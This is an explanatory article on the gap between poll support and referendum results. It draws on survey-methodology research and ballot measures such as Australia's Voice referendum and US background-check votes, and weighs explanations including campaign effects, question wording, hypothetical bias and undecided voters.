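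Newspoll, the regular poll for The Australian newspaper, had 56% in favour and 37% against in early February 2023. Support fell to 46% in early June and 43% in late June, when opponents led for the first time in that series, with 47%. It was 41% in mid-July, 38% in early September and 37% in the final poll. On 14 October, 39.9% voted yes, and no won in all six states.

Polls showed almost the whole fall in support during the campaign. The final poll had Yes at 39%, excluding undecided voters, which was within a point of the result. Differences in turnout can't explain much of the fall, because voting is compulsory in Australia. Campaign spending can't explain much either, because the Yes campaign outspent its opponents.

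The No campaign focused on missing details. Parliament would have decided how the Voice worked after the referendum, and the campaign's best-known slogan was "If you don't know, vote no". Other opponents, including the Indigenous senator Lidia Thorpe, thought an advisory body was too weak and wanted a treaty first. The two groups would not have agreed on an alternative, but they could both vote No without one.

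Most of the fall in Newspoll came after the Liberals' decision, which fits the idea that voters follow their party. But press scrutiny and No advertising increased over the same months, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the party's decision. The slogan also appealed directly to caution. The first two views often describe the same event, in which campaigners raise doubts and voters decide not to take the risk.

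### When campaigns raise support for change

Some campaigns build support instead. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty on European union and then approved it in a second referendum, and Irish voters did the same with the treaties of Nice and Lisbon. Atikcan (2015), in *Asking the public twice*, finds that Yes campaigners had learned from their defeats. The second time, they stressed the concessions they had won from the EU and raised doubts of their own, about the risks of another no.

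Anger at politicians can also help a proposal. The largest rise in support among Renwick's 34 referendums came in New Zealand in 1992, when most politicians opposed electoral reform and voters wanted to punish them. Voting yes was fairly safe, because it would only lead to a second, binding referendum the following year.

These cases show that campaigns don't always reduce support for change. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that support falls when voters hear persuasive objections they hadn't considered, especially from politicians they trust. Some initiatives could still win if that claim is true.

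On 29 November 2026, 59.8% of Swiss voters backed a ban on selling and using noisy fireworks, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026). Swissinfo's *November 29 votes* reported that the initiative had been well ahead in the first poll. Opponents argued that local rules were enough and that a national ban would undermine Swiss traditions, but the initiative kept its majority. An initiative to cut taxes for some married couples was on the same ballot. Its support had collapsed by mid-November, according to *Fairness-Initiative bricht ein, Kriegsmaterialgesetz bleibt offen* (Kleinschmidt, 2026), and 58.9% voted against it.

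## The view that surveys and ballots ask different questions

The explanations that caution or a campaign turned people against a proposal assume that they supported it to begin with. Some researchers doubt that they did. They think that many respondents had no settled opinion, and that others answered an easier question than the one on the ballot.

### Answers without opinions

The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse, a political scientist, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. He found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

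People's answers in the first and second interviews predicted their answers in the third about equally well. If people had simply changed their minds between interviews, the second set of answers should have predicted the third better, because there had been less time for change. The only believable explanation Converse could find was that a hard core of people had opinions that never changed and everyone else answered at random.

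If a share h of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who take the same side twice is h + (1 − h)/2. This equals 13 in 20, or 65%, when h is 30%.

This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had real opinions on it. The model fitted answers to the other questions a little less well, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed sides.

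He also checked whether badly written questions were to blame. People who had brought up a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it, almost as stable as people's party loyalties. So the questions seem to have worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

In Zaller and Feldman's more charitable account, respondents draw on real but conflicting reasons. In both accounts, a yes in one interview does not reliably predict the same person's answer in the next.

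Random answers can't create a large majority on their own, however. Survey support is

h × s + (1 − h) × a

where s is the yes share among people with fixed opinions and a is the yes share among everyone else. Suppose that 30% of people have fixed opinions and 40% of those are in favour. If everyone else tosses a coin, the poll shows 47% support. If 70% of them say yes, it shows 61%, and the proposal seems to have a comfortable majority although most people with an opinion oppose it. The argument therefore needs evidence that people without opinions lean towards yes.

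### The habit of agreeing

Some of that evidence comes from the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who put opposite statements to two comparable groups. One group heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% agreed. The other heard that social conditions are more to blame. If the wording made no difference, 59.6% should have disagreed, but only 43.2% did (Kalton and Schuman, 1982, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*). At least roughly one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

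The US General Social Survey ran a related test in 1974 and 1982. It asked half the respondents whether they agreed or disagreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half chose between men being better suited, women being better suited and the two being equal. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that in 1974, 47.0% of those asked to agree or disagree said men were better suited, compared with 33.1% of those given the three options. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%. The gap between the two versions that year was 22 points among people with less than twelve years of schooling and 4 points among those with more than twelve.

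These effects of 13 to 16 points are several times larger than the average gap in final polls, but they probably exaggerate the problem for issue polls. The second version of the politics question also reminded people that men and women might be equally suited, so acquiescence may not explain the whole difference. Most issue polls ask whether people favour or oppose a policy, rather than whether they agree with a statement, and Kalton and Schuman report that adding "or oppose" to a bare "do you favour" usually makes little difference. A ballot is also a yes-or-no question, so people may have the same habit of saying yes when they vote.

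Spelling out a real alternative or slanting the question tends to have a bigger effect. YouGov tested three versions of a question on leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. Compared with the neutral version, wording that favoured leaving moved the result 18 points, and wording that favoured staying moved it 13.

People without an opinion often give one when asked. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 30% of respondents gave views on bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. When interviewers offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer gave a view.

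A majority doesn't necessarily shrink when people with weak opinions drop out. In 1974, 78% of respondents to the General Social Survey said that local courts were not harsh enough with criminals. In a second version of the question, interviewers also asked whether people felt they lacked the information to say, and the figure fell to 60% because many more people gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 84% wanted harsher courts in the first version and 85% in the second. Most of Schuman and Presser's experiments of this kind had the same result. People with weak opinions had leaned the same way as everyone else, which counts against the idea that they inflate support.

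### Labels on food that contains DNA

In January 2015 Jayson Lusk, an economist at Oklahoma State University, asked Americans about mandatory food labels. Big Think reported that 82% supported them for food produced with genetic engineering and 80% for food containing DNA. Nearly all food contains DNA. Lusk explained in *DNA labels* that the question was one of ten on food policy that 1,015 people answered.

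The respondents weren't agreeing to everything, since only 39% supported a tax on sugary soft drinks, according to BevNET's *Is Evolution in Your DNA?*. A tax has a more obvious cost than a label, which sounds useful and free.

A later survey, reported in McFadden and Lusk's *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food* (2016), gave almost the same result. Support was 84% for labels on food with genetically modified ingredients and 80% for labels on food with DNA, and 32% of respondents thought that vegetables had no DNA, according to Reason's *80 Percent of Americans Want to Label Food That Contains DNA*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New study confirms that 80 percent of Americans support labeling of foods* pointed out that the question this time didn't make clear whether the DNA label would be compulsory.

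Some respondents probably took "DNA" to mean something scientists had added to the food, which is a reasonable guess when a researcher asks about labelling it. If so, they were expressing a general wish to know what is in their food rather than judging the policy in the question. Many supporters of labels for genetically modified food may have been doing the same.

The wish for those labels may still be real, and some of the people who want them may not be confused. But most of McFadden and Lusk's respondents preferred to leave decisions about genetically modified food to experts, and the two economists doubt that polls like these are a good basis for policy.

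### Two kinds of public opinion

David Moore, a pollster who has worked at Gallup, thinks many issue polls make the public look more engaged than it is. In *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls* (Moore, 2011), he complains that pollsters push people who have no opinion to give one, and then count weak opinions together with strong ones.

Moore's remedy is to ask how upset people would be if they didn't get their way. He tried it in a poll on whether New York City should have more bicycle lanes. Supporters were asked how upset they would be if the city built no more lanes, and opponents how upset they were that it was building them. Moore treated anyone who was "not too" or "not at all" upset as having no opinion. By that test, most New Yorkers had no opinion, and the rest split about evenly. Marist and Quinnipiac polls from around the same time, which didn't include the follow-up,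 found large majorities in favour and only 6% to 7% with no opinion.

Moore's test is probably too strict. A voter with a mild preference can still act on it, because ticking a box takes the same effort however strongly someone feels. The test may also be harder for supporters of change to pass, because loss aversion would make opponents more upset about losing something they have than supporters would be about missing out on something new. Still, mild supporters are presumably the easiest for a campaign to win over or discourage from voting.

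Moore also objects when pollsters teach respondents about an issue and then report the answers as existing opinion. In November 2010, an ABC News/Washington Post poll briefly gave respondents the arguments for and against full-body scanners at airports. It found 64% in favour, 32% against and only 4% unsure. At best, he argues, the result predicts what people would think if they all heard those arguments in that form. In *A Brief Comment on David Moore's Article*, Schuman (2011) pointed out that researchers had long studied weak and missing opinions.

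Moore later applied his argument to ballots. Background checks for gun buyers had received far less support in state votes than in national polls, which led Nate Cohn of The New York Times to suggest that voters don't really want what they tell pollsters they want. Moore (2022) replied in *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* that national polls and state ballots measure opinion "in different ways, among different groups of citizens, at different times".

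Cohn had listed most of the differences between polls and ballot measures himself. The text of a ballot measure is more complicated than a poll question, people vote on it after a campaign, and they may feel more responsible for the outcome. That list includes both campaigning and caution, so Moore's argument doesn't really compete with explanations based on them. Moore is mainly warning against treating the ballot as the right answer and the poll as a failed attempt at it.

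### What people say they would pay

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate the value of something with no market price, such as a wetland. They often ask people what they would pay to protect it, and people tend to name a higher amount than they actually pay. Researchers call this hypothetical bias and measure it by dividing the hypothetical payment by the real payment for the same thing, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

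List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and concluded that people overstate their preferences by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) drew 83 comparisons from 28 studies and reported a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of only 1.35.

The two results are closer than they look. The mean ratio in the second analysis was 2.60, which Murphy and colleagues describe as consistent with List and Gallet. People overstated moderately in the typical study, but a few very large ratios, the highest of them 25, pulled the mean well above the median of 1.35.

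The analyses also included different studies. List and Gallet counted some that asked how much money people would accept to give something up, and some that used different methods to measure the hypothetical and real values. Murphy and colleagues excluded both kinds. They had noticed that one of List and Gallet's main findings, that people overstate more when selling than when buying, depended largely on two extreme ratios from a single study.

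List and Gallet also found that people overstate less for private goods, such as a pint of strawberries, than for public goods, such as a park. This finding held up better, though Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in their own data. If it's right, issue polls are probably more prone to overstatement, because most policies are more like public goods.

Their firmest conclusion was that overstatement grows with the amount stated. They predicted almost none when people say $10 and a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50. But their simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at about $7, so these figures are rough. They point out that nobody has a good theory of why people overstate, and without one it is hard to say which model is right.

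These ratios don't convert into percentage points of a vote. Suppose a measure would cost each household $50. Someone who says they would pay $200 but would really pay $100 votes yes either way. Overstating changes the vote only for people who say they would pay more than $50 but in fact would not. Murphy and colleagues also left out 13 studies because they gave no values in dollars. Those studies are the most like a ballot, since they compared the share of people who said yes hypothetically with the share who said yes for real.

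### A survey and a vote in Corvallis

Corvallis, a city in Oregon, held a referendum on raising money for open space, and Vossler and colleagues compared the result with a survey on the same measure in *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003). The survey matched the vote closely, but only if they counted every undecided respondent as a no. The same was true of their estimates of what the average household would pay:

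| Basis of the estimate | Average per household |
|---|---|
| Referendum votes | $48.89 |
| Survey, leaving out the undecided | $75.43 |
| Survey, counting the undecided as no | $49.67 |

Leaving out the undecided, as many poll analysts do, gives a ratio of 1.54, while counting them as no gives 1.02. Under the earlier rule for undecided voters, the gap can be at most u × s, and in Corvallis it is that large.

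This supports the idea that people answer fairly accurately when surveyed about the actual measure. Those who said yes in Corvallis seem to have meant it, and support looked stronger than it was because people who weren't sure were ignored. But matching totals can't prove that the undecided all voted no. Some may have stayed at home, and others may have voted yes while an equal number of people who had said yes did not.

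The rule doesn't work everywhere either. Late undecided voters in Britain's EU referendum split almost evenly, so counting them all against leaving would have understated support for Leave. The rule may suit measures like the one in Corvallis, where people who can't decide whether something is worth the money can easily vote no to avoid paying.

### Can better questions remove the bias?

One remedy is to state the cost. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in studies that asked people to choose between options or vote on a measure than in those that mostly asked them to name a figure. For the same stated value, people in the choice studies actually paid about 50% more. The drop in British support for a basic income when it comes with higher taxes suggests that cost can matter in polls too. But the two sides rarely agree on what a policy will cost, so a pollster who names a figure may be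 taking sides.

Researchers can also use a "cheap talk" script, in which they warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask them not to. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 studies and found that this lowers stated values by about 20% on average. A 20% cut would bring the median ratio of 1.35 down to 1.08, which is close to no bias, but would bring a ratio of 2.60 down only to 2.08.

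A third approach is to ask people how certain they are and count a yes only if they are confident. Loomis (2014) reports that analysts can use these answers to lower stated values until they match real payments. But the result depends on the cutoff, and *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* notes that several are possible. Suppose 60 people in 100 say yes. Of these, 15 rate their certainty at 10 out of 10, another 20 at 8 or 9, and the rest lower. Support is 15% with a cutoff of 10 and 35% with a cutoff of 8. The analyst can't tell which figure is right without real behaviour to check against.

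Finally, researchers can tell people that their answers will count, for instance because officials will consider the results when deciding whether to go ahead. Economists call this consequentiality. Saying yes then carries some risk of having to pay. This method works only if respondents believe they would have to pay for the benefit as well as receive it. If they expect someone else to pay, they have a reason to exaggerate their support.

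An earlier analysis, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), found that all four approaches significantly reduced the bias. It tested stated cost in the form of a choice between priced options. Cheap talk reduced the bias by 41%, consequentiality by 95% and certainty questions by 99%, though the freedom to choose a cutoff may have raised the last figure. Consequentiality is hard to use in an issue poll because there is usually no decision coming up and pollsters can't honestly promise one.

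### Preferences nobody has had to act on

Defenders of issue polls can reply that a preference may be real even if nobody has had to act on it. Most people have never stood trial, but they want trials to be fair. Voters may also want a law's goal but vote no because they dislike the particular law, its cost or its sponsors.

Good evidence supports this reply. Converse found stable opinions among people who already cared about an issue, whether or not they had ever voted on it. Most Swiss voters still saw merit in national service for everyone when they rejected it. Surveys can also track real change even when their wording inflates the level of support. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of Americans who thought men better suited to politics fell by about 9 points in both versions of the question. Schuman and Scott argued in 1987 that no set of questions can validly measure preferences. Moore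 (2011), in *Three Schools of Thought on "Public Opinion" Measures*, calls this position nihilism. Schuman and Scott's own later figures suggest that their argument goes too far.

The reply is less useful for predicting a vote. A person who really wants informative food labels might vote for or against a labelling law that raises prices. Pollsters can find out more by stating a policy's drawbacks, naming the alternative and offering "no opinion" as an answer. If a majority still supports the policy, that support is hard to dismiss as an accident of wording, even when no vote is planned.

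Differences in the question also can't explain every large gap. Support for "Pro Service public" collapsed within weeks, although the initiative itself didn't change. Perhaps the early respondents had no real opinion yet, but that explanation is hard to distinguish from the view that campaigns wear support down.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations. If early supporters have no real opinion, many should change their answer between two interviews held before the campaign starts, and a similar number of early opponents should switch to support. If early supporters have a real opinion that the campaign changes, their answers should hold steady until they hear the arguments against the proposal, and then move mostly towards no.

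## The view that polls mostly get it right

If polls usually come close to the result, there is a much smaller gap for voters' caution, campaigns and question wording to explain. People remember collapses in support, like the one in Australia, better than they remember a measure that polled at 58% and won with 57%.

That measure was a real one, which Ohio voters passed in November 2023 with 57% of the vote. It put a right to abortion into the state constitution. A poll of Ohio voters a month earlier had found 58% in favour. Lewitus uses results like this in *2023 ballot initiatives show value of policy polls for legislators* to argue that legislators should take polls on policy more seriously. Lewitus works at the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), a University of Maryland group that runs such polls.

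### PPC's evidence

In one of PPC's examples, the vote showed more support than the survey. In a 2022 national survey, 79% of respondents wanted to ban foreign spending on candidate elections and ballot measures, and the next year 86% of Maine voters backed a ban. National surveys on abortion also came within 7 points of the Ohio result, although they asked different questions. In PPC's survey, 57% opposed making abortion a crime. In another, 61% wanted it legal in all or most cases, and in a third, 64% opposed the overturning of Roe v. Wade. Lewitus reports that poll support for abortion rights, adjusted for each state's party balance and demographics, also matched the results of five state votes in 2022.

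The article gives no percentages for term limits, marijuana or the minimum wage. It reports only that polls had shown majority support and that every ballot measure on these subjects in the past decade had passed. *Issue Polling Predicts Results of 2023 Ballot Initiatives* (2023), a newsletter from Voice of the People, a nonprofit that promotes PPC's surveys, makes the same claim about these subjects and about independent commissions for drawing electoral districts.

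The claim that people reject sweeping change when they have to decide is wrong about marijuana, unless it leaves out full legalisation. Voters approved recreational marijuana 13 times and rejected it four times between 2012 and autumn 2022, according to the Tax Policy Center, a US research group.

The view that polls mostly get it right held for the minimum wage until 2024. Voters approved all 24 measures to raise it between 1998 and 2023, then rejected two in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California, Massachusetts become first states to reject minimum wage increase ballot measures* (2024). The California measure had 49.2% support with nearly all votes counted. It would have set the minimum at $18 an hour, the highest figure ever put to a statewide vote. California already had the second-highest rate in the country, and many people who want a higher minimum wage presumably thought $18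 was too much.

### The right side and the right margin

PPC conflates two claims, that polls pick the winning side and that they get the margin roughly right. The Ohio and Maine figures are evidence about the margin, but a list of popular measures that passed is evidence only about picking the winning side, which is much easier to get right.

A poll that overstates support for a measure predicts the wrong result only if the error is larger than the measure's lead over 50%. If the error is 10 points, a measure that polls at 58% would fail, but one that polls at 79% would still win easily. Campaigners mostly pay to put popular ideas on the ballot (Lewitus puts the average cost at $4 million), so polls can have an excellent record of predicting results even if they overstate support by a lot.

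California's ballot in November 2016 is a good test because the pollsters covered ten measures and used the official title and summary of each. DiCamillo (2016), in *Voters inclined to support many of this year's statewide ballot propositions*, reported the final poll, which ended eight days before the vote. Seven measures had at least 55% support, and all seven passed, according to the list of results in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 63, Background Checks for Ammunition Purchases*. The other three were close:

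| Measure | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the death penalty | 51% | 45% | Failed |
| Speed up death sentences | 48% | 42% | Passed |
| Cap what the state pays for drugs | 47% | 47% | Failed |

The poll picked the winning side on eight of the nine measures where it showed one side ahead. The same pollsters had also predicted margins well. In 2010 their final poll showed marijuana legalisation losing by 7 points, which was the actual margin.

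Their September poll was a worse guide. Nine of the ten measures were in both polls. Between the two, the undecided share fell by about 14 points on average, while support rose by 1 point and opposition by 12. The drug-price measure led by 50% to 16% in September, with 34% undecided, and ended up level. Some voters must have moved in each direction, but the net effect is close to counting the undecided as noes, as in Corvallis.

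Pollsters at the state university in Arkansas got six of 45 statewide elections wrong, according to their own published record (Arkansas Poll, 2022). Most of the errors were on measures that few people had heard of, or where the campaign was about something other than the text. In 2008, for example, the pollsters asked about cohabiting couples, as the ballot did, but the campaign became an argument about gay people.

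This is a respectable record, but most of it comes from vote-intention polls. Lewitus uses it to defend polls on policy in general, most of which are issue polls. Lewitus also concedes that standard polls may be inadequate when people know little about an issue or a proposal is too detailed to describe in a question. In these cases, PPC briefs respondents and shows them the arguments on both sides before asking for their view.

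### Background checks for gun buyers

Issue polls did far worse on background checks. US federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check buyers' records. For more than two decades, 80% to 90% of Americans have told pollsters they would extend the checks to private sales, according to The Trace, a news site that covers guns.

Nate Cohn compared that support with votes in four states. He took his survey figures from a model by the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and Devin Caughey, which estimates support in each state from national polls. Moore reprinted the estimates in his reply to Cohn.

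Polls on the measures show what happened between the estimates and the votes. The Nevada figures come from Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*, and the Maine figures come from its *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. For Washington state, the early poll is in the Washington Examiner's *Poll* and the late one is in the University of Washington's *KCTS-9 Washington Poll* (2014). Both California polls are DiCamillo's.

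| State | Estimate from national polls | Early poll on the measure | Late poll on the measure | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2016 (ammunition) | 91% | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| Washington, 2014 | 81% | 72% | 64% | 59% |
| Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 66% | 54% and 59% | 50.4% |
| Maine, 2016 | 83% | 66% | 52% | 48.2% |

The estimates were 30 points too high on average, while the late polls were about 3 points too high, or 6 if the undecided are left out. Both predicted a win in all four states and were wrong only about Maine, so they would be rated equally good if only the winners were counted. By that standard, the 86% estimate for Nevada would count as a success, although the measure passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million.

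On election day, Fortune's *4 Gun Control Measures Are Expected to Pass on Tuesday* (2016) carried a Reuters report that polls favoured gun measures in four states. Three of the measures passed, so the forecast was fair, but it gave readers little idea of how close two of the votes would be.

Some of the estimates may be too high. KQED's *Ammo Background Checks Draw Overwhelming Support in California Poll* reported that when pollsters asked the state's registered voters directly in January 2016, 80% favoured checks on ammunition buyers. That is 11 points below the estimate, but still 17 points above the share of the vote in favour. In Maine, the estimate may be too low, since a 2013 state poll found 89.6% in favour of checks on all buyers.

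In each state, the largest drop came between the estimate of support for the general idea and the first poll on the measure. In Maine, that poll was 17 points below the estimate, and support fell another 14 points by late October and 4 more by the vote. The three drops were about 20, 10 and 6 points in Nevada, and 9, 8 and 5 in Washington. In California, the first drop was 31 points. Support then barely moved in the polls, and support in the vote was higher than in the last poll. These figures are rough, because different pollsters were involved and the California campaign was well under way by September.

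### Cohn's reading and Mellman's reply

Cohn mainly observed that the votes followed party lines. The results looked much like the 2016 presidential vote, even county by county, and showed no sign of the near-consensus in the surveys. He concluded that if voters support liberal policies only when a pollster asks, that support "may not count for much".

He also wrote that Hillary Clinton had done better than background checks in the same states. Moore found that she hadn't. In 2016 the gun measures ran slightly ahead of her in California, Nevada and Maine, and 17 points ahead in Washington.

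Mark Mellman, a Democratic pollster who had worked for the Nevada campaign, rejected the comparison itself. In *Polls vs. initiative results*, he argues that ballot results are often a poor measure of what people think about an issue, because legal language puts voters off, opponents hunt for flaws in the text, and a vote can turn into a test of party loyalty. He has an interest in defending polls, but he also has evidence that Cohn lacked. His firm tested several drafts of ballot language describing the same law, and support varied by 25 points.

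But confusing language can't explain the whole drop. Nevada's measure passed even though the ballot question began "Shall Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes be amended". Maine's lost with a question that began about as plainly as a poll question, "Do you want to require background checks". The Maine question then mentioned gun loans as well as sales (under the word "transfer"), punishments, and a list of exceptions. Voters may have understood it well enough and disliked what they read.

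The evidence for party loyalty is stronger, and Cohn and Mellman agree on this point. Mellman had warned the Nevada campaign that more than half the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both, and that the campaign would be in trouble if people voted by identity. *Vote on Question 3* (2016) reports that 92% of Clinton supporters and 30% of Trump supporters backed the measure in Maine's September poll. Yet national polls regularly find high support for background checks among Republicans.

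The Maine results by county show the same split. The measure won 64% of the vote in Cumberland County, which Clinton won by 26 points, and 27% in Somerset County, which Trump won by 23 points. Across all 16 counties, the yes vote was lower where Trump's lead was larger (a correlation of −0.94). Some of that probably reflects gun ownership rather than party, since 41% of gun owners in the September poll backed the measure, compared with 84% of other voters.

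Turnout explains very little of the gap between estimated support and the result. Maine's official count was 366,770 in favour and 394,157 against (Maine State Legislature, *An Act To Require Background Checks for Gun Sales*), in a state of about 1.33 million people. Even if everyone who didn't vote on the measure, including every child, had been in favour, support in the whole population would have been 70%, well short of the estimated 83%. In the September poll, people who were certain to vote were also more supportive of the measure than people who were less sure.

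### Wanting a law and trusting its text

Mellman treats most attacks on a measure's text as dishonest, and some were. Opponents in Nevada won votes by claiming that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime, although the measure specifically exempted such loans.

Other objections had more substance. In Maine's official voter guide, a gun owners' group wrote, "Even if you favor background checks, this bill is fatally flawed." One of its examples was lending a rifle to a neighbour the evening before a hunt. The exception for hunting applied only if the whole loan took place during the hunt, so the group seems to have been right that the bill didn't exempt such a loan.

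Nevada's law had a serious flaw that neither of these arguments addressed. It required the FBI to run the new checks, which supporters had advertised as a way to spare Nevada taxpayers the cost. After the vote the FBI refused, and the state's attorney general, who had opposed the measure, declared it unenforceable. The law went unenforced until legislators rewrote it in 2019 to have the state run the checks. A voter who wanted background checks would have had good reason to distrust this particular text.

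In January 2016, Yale researchers found that 77% of Americans favoured universal background checks, but 41% thought federal law already required them. Many respondents were therefore endorsing what they thought was already the law, while the ballots made clear that a yes vote would change it. In the same survey, 53% wanted stricter gun laws in general, which was much closer to the average vote of 55% in Cohn's four states, although those states lean Democratic and the survey was national.

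Cohn was right that nobody should have read 86% in a survey to mean an easy win. He had much less basis for suggesting that voters don't want background checks, because the ballots tested four particular laws after partisan campaigns. He also chose an extreme case. He first called the gap on guns an order of magnitude larger than on other issues, but later in the article wrote that voter identification and parental notification for abortion had fallen short of their polling by nearly as much. Both are conservative policies, so the problem isn't confined to liberal ones.

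In July 2022, a survey of 924 registered Nevada voters for The Nevada Independent found that vast majorities still supported universal background checks. The rewritten law had by then been in force for more than two years, so those voters were supporting the status quo.

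## How large the gap is and when it opens

The four views lead to different predictions about when the gap should open.

- If campaigns wear support down, early polls on a ballot measure should be far above the result and final polls close to it.
- If people draw back when their choice counts, a gap should remain even in final polls.
- If surveys and ballots ask different questions, support should drop as soon as pollsters stop asking about the general idea and start using the ballot's wording.
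- If polls mostly get it right, errors should be small and go in both directions.

Most of the gap seems to open before the final polls, which overstate support for change by only two or three points on average. This suggests that campaigns and question wording explain more of the gap than last-minute caution does. But timing can't fully separate these explanations, because a voter who hears a new objection on the last day looks the same in the figures as one who loses their nerve, and caution could also build up over a whole campaign.

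### How often change wins

Voters often accept change. Fisher and Renwick counted 268 national referendums held in democracies other than Switzerland between 1990 and June 2016. Change won a majority of the votes in 186 of them (69%). It took effect in only 106 (40%), because many countries also require a minimum turnout or the support of a minimum share of the electorate.

Most of that difference comes from votes that citizens forced by petition. Change won a majority in 83 of these 109 votes (76%) but passed in only 22 (20%). In the other 159 referendums, 65% of proposals won a majority and 52% passed. Fisher and Renwick conclude that voters really back change between 40% and 69% of the time. The lower figure counts as failures some proposals that most people wanted, and the higher one counts as victories votes that opponents boycotted.

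These rates don't show whether surveys overstate support, because a proposal can get a much smaller share of the vote than it had in polls and still pass. Governments also choose many of the questions put to a vote, and presumably prefer ones they expect to win.

In Fisher and Renwick's preliminary count, a prime minister opposed the change in only 21 of the 268 referendums. The change took effect after one of those, Malta's 2011 vote to allow divorce. They published this figure the day before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, which its prime minister opposed. They wrote that it "does not bode particularly well" for Leave, but Leave won.

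### Final polls

Final polls overstate support for change, but not by much. The average gap in Fisher and Renwick's 99 referendums is 3.3 points, or 1.5 points without the 19 votes in which the polls were off by more than 10 points.

Fewer than one in five referendums therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the total. The 19 large misses can't all have been in the same direction. The two averages imply that these misses favoured the status quo by about 11 points on average, which is too low if all of them were more than 10 points out in that direction, since a few were out by 20 or even 40. Fisher and Renwick attribute some of these misses to obscure referendums and others to poor polling, neither of which has much to do with caution.

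They also list 34 referendums in which final polls put the change option between 40% and 60%. None of the 19 large misses is among them. Grouped by poll average, they look like this:

| Final polls for change | Referendums | Change won a majority | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–45% | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 45–50% | 11 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 50–55% | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 55–60% | 6 | 6 | 0.7 |

Change won 12 of the 15 votes in which final polls put it above 50% (Fisher and Renwick give 12 of 16 in their text). The polls had the eventual winner ahead in 29 of the 34 votes. Change won two of the five votes that the polls got wrong. The larger surprise was in Costa Rica in 2007, when a free-trade agreement polled at 43.9% and got 51.6%.

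The average gap across all 34 is 1.6 points, but it falls to 1.0 if the 2015 Greek vote is counted the other way. Because one disputed case changes the average this much, the average is not strong evidence of a general rule.

Undecided voters could produce a gap of this size even if everyone else votes as they said they would. Suppose the two sides are level and 10% of respondents are undecided. If the undecided vote two to one for the status quo, the gap is 0.10 × (0.5 − 0.333), or 1.7 points, which is also the average Fisher and Renwick found in the 20 closest contests. Caution may be why the undecided lean that way.

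British polls had a similar lean until 2016. Fisher and Renwick compared polls from the last week of ten UK referendum campaigns with the results and found that the polls overstated support for change in seven of the ten, and by 2.25 points on average across all ten. Every poll from the last month overstated support for change in four of the referendums and understated it in one, on giving the Scottish parliament powers over tax. Pack's *Pollsters consistently under-estimate the ‘status quo’ vote in their final referendum polls* reports gaps of 6 points for the 2011 vote on Welsh devolution, 4 for the 2011 vote on the alternative vote system and 2 for the 2014 vote on Scottish independence.

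On this record, Fisher and Renwick thought Remain had a reasonable chance of beating even its best poll in the EU referendum. But *Why Do Polls Fail?* (2021) reports that all seven members of the British Polling Council that published final polls overstated support for Remain. A YouGov poll on the day put Leave at 48%, but Leave won 51.9%, a gap of minus 4 points. The paper's main explanation is non-response, meaning that people who answer pollsters differ from those who don't. This can make a poll wrong in either direction without anyone changing their mind.

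Errors in polls on American state referendums also go both ways. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins examined 438 public polls from between 2003 and 2010. HuffPost reported that the polls missed the margin by 7.8 points on average and that about a quarter had the wrong side winning. On subjects like education and tax cuts, the errors were more or less random. Hopkins found predictable errors only on subjects like same-sex marriage, immigration and marijuana, where people may not want to tell a stranger what they think.

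### Polls earlier in the campaign

The gap is several times larger a few months before the vote. Jarvis (2015), in *Who Changes Their Minds?*, studied 89 California ballot measures from 1998 to 2010. All of them appeared in the Field Poll, whose interviewers read out the official ballot language. The first poll came about four months before the vote on average. Between that poll and the result, support fell by nearly 11 points, excluding undecided respondents.

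The wording nearly always stayed the same, so differences in the question can't explain much of that fall. Jarvis also found no link between the change in support and a measure's length or reading difficulty.

The fall in support nearly disappears if undecided respondents stay in the figures. On average, the yes vote was within 1.4 points of support in the first poll, while opposition grew by nearly 18 points. Counting every undecided respondent as a no would have predicted the average result well, as it did in the Corvallis vote on open space. But the undecided share often rose between the first and second polls before dropping in the last one, so some early supporters may have become unsure before they became opposed.

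Individual measures varied a lot. Seventeen finished more than 20 points below their first poll, and 14 finished above it, usually by only a few points. Only 26 of the 46 measures that started with more than 50% support passed, as did 4 of the 19 that started behind. The last polls predicted results much better than the first. Leaving out the undecided, the correlation between support and the eventual vote rose from 0.38 in first polls to 0.87 in last polls, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

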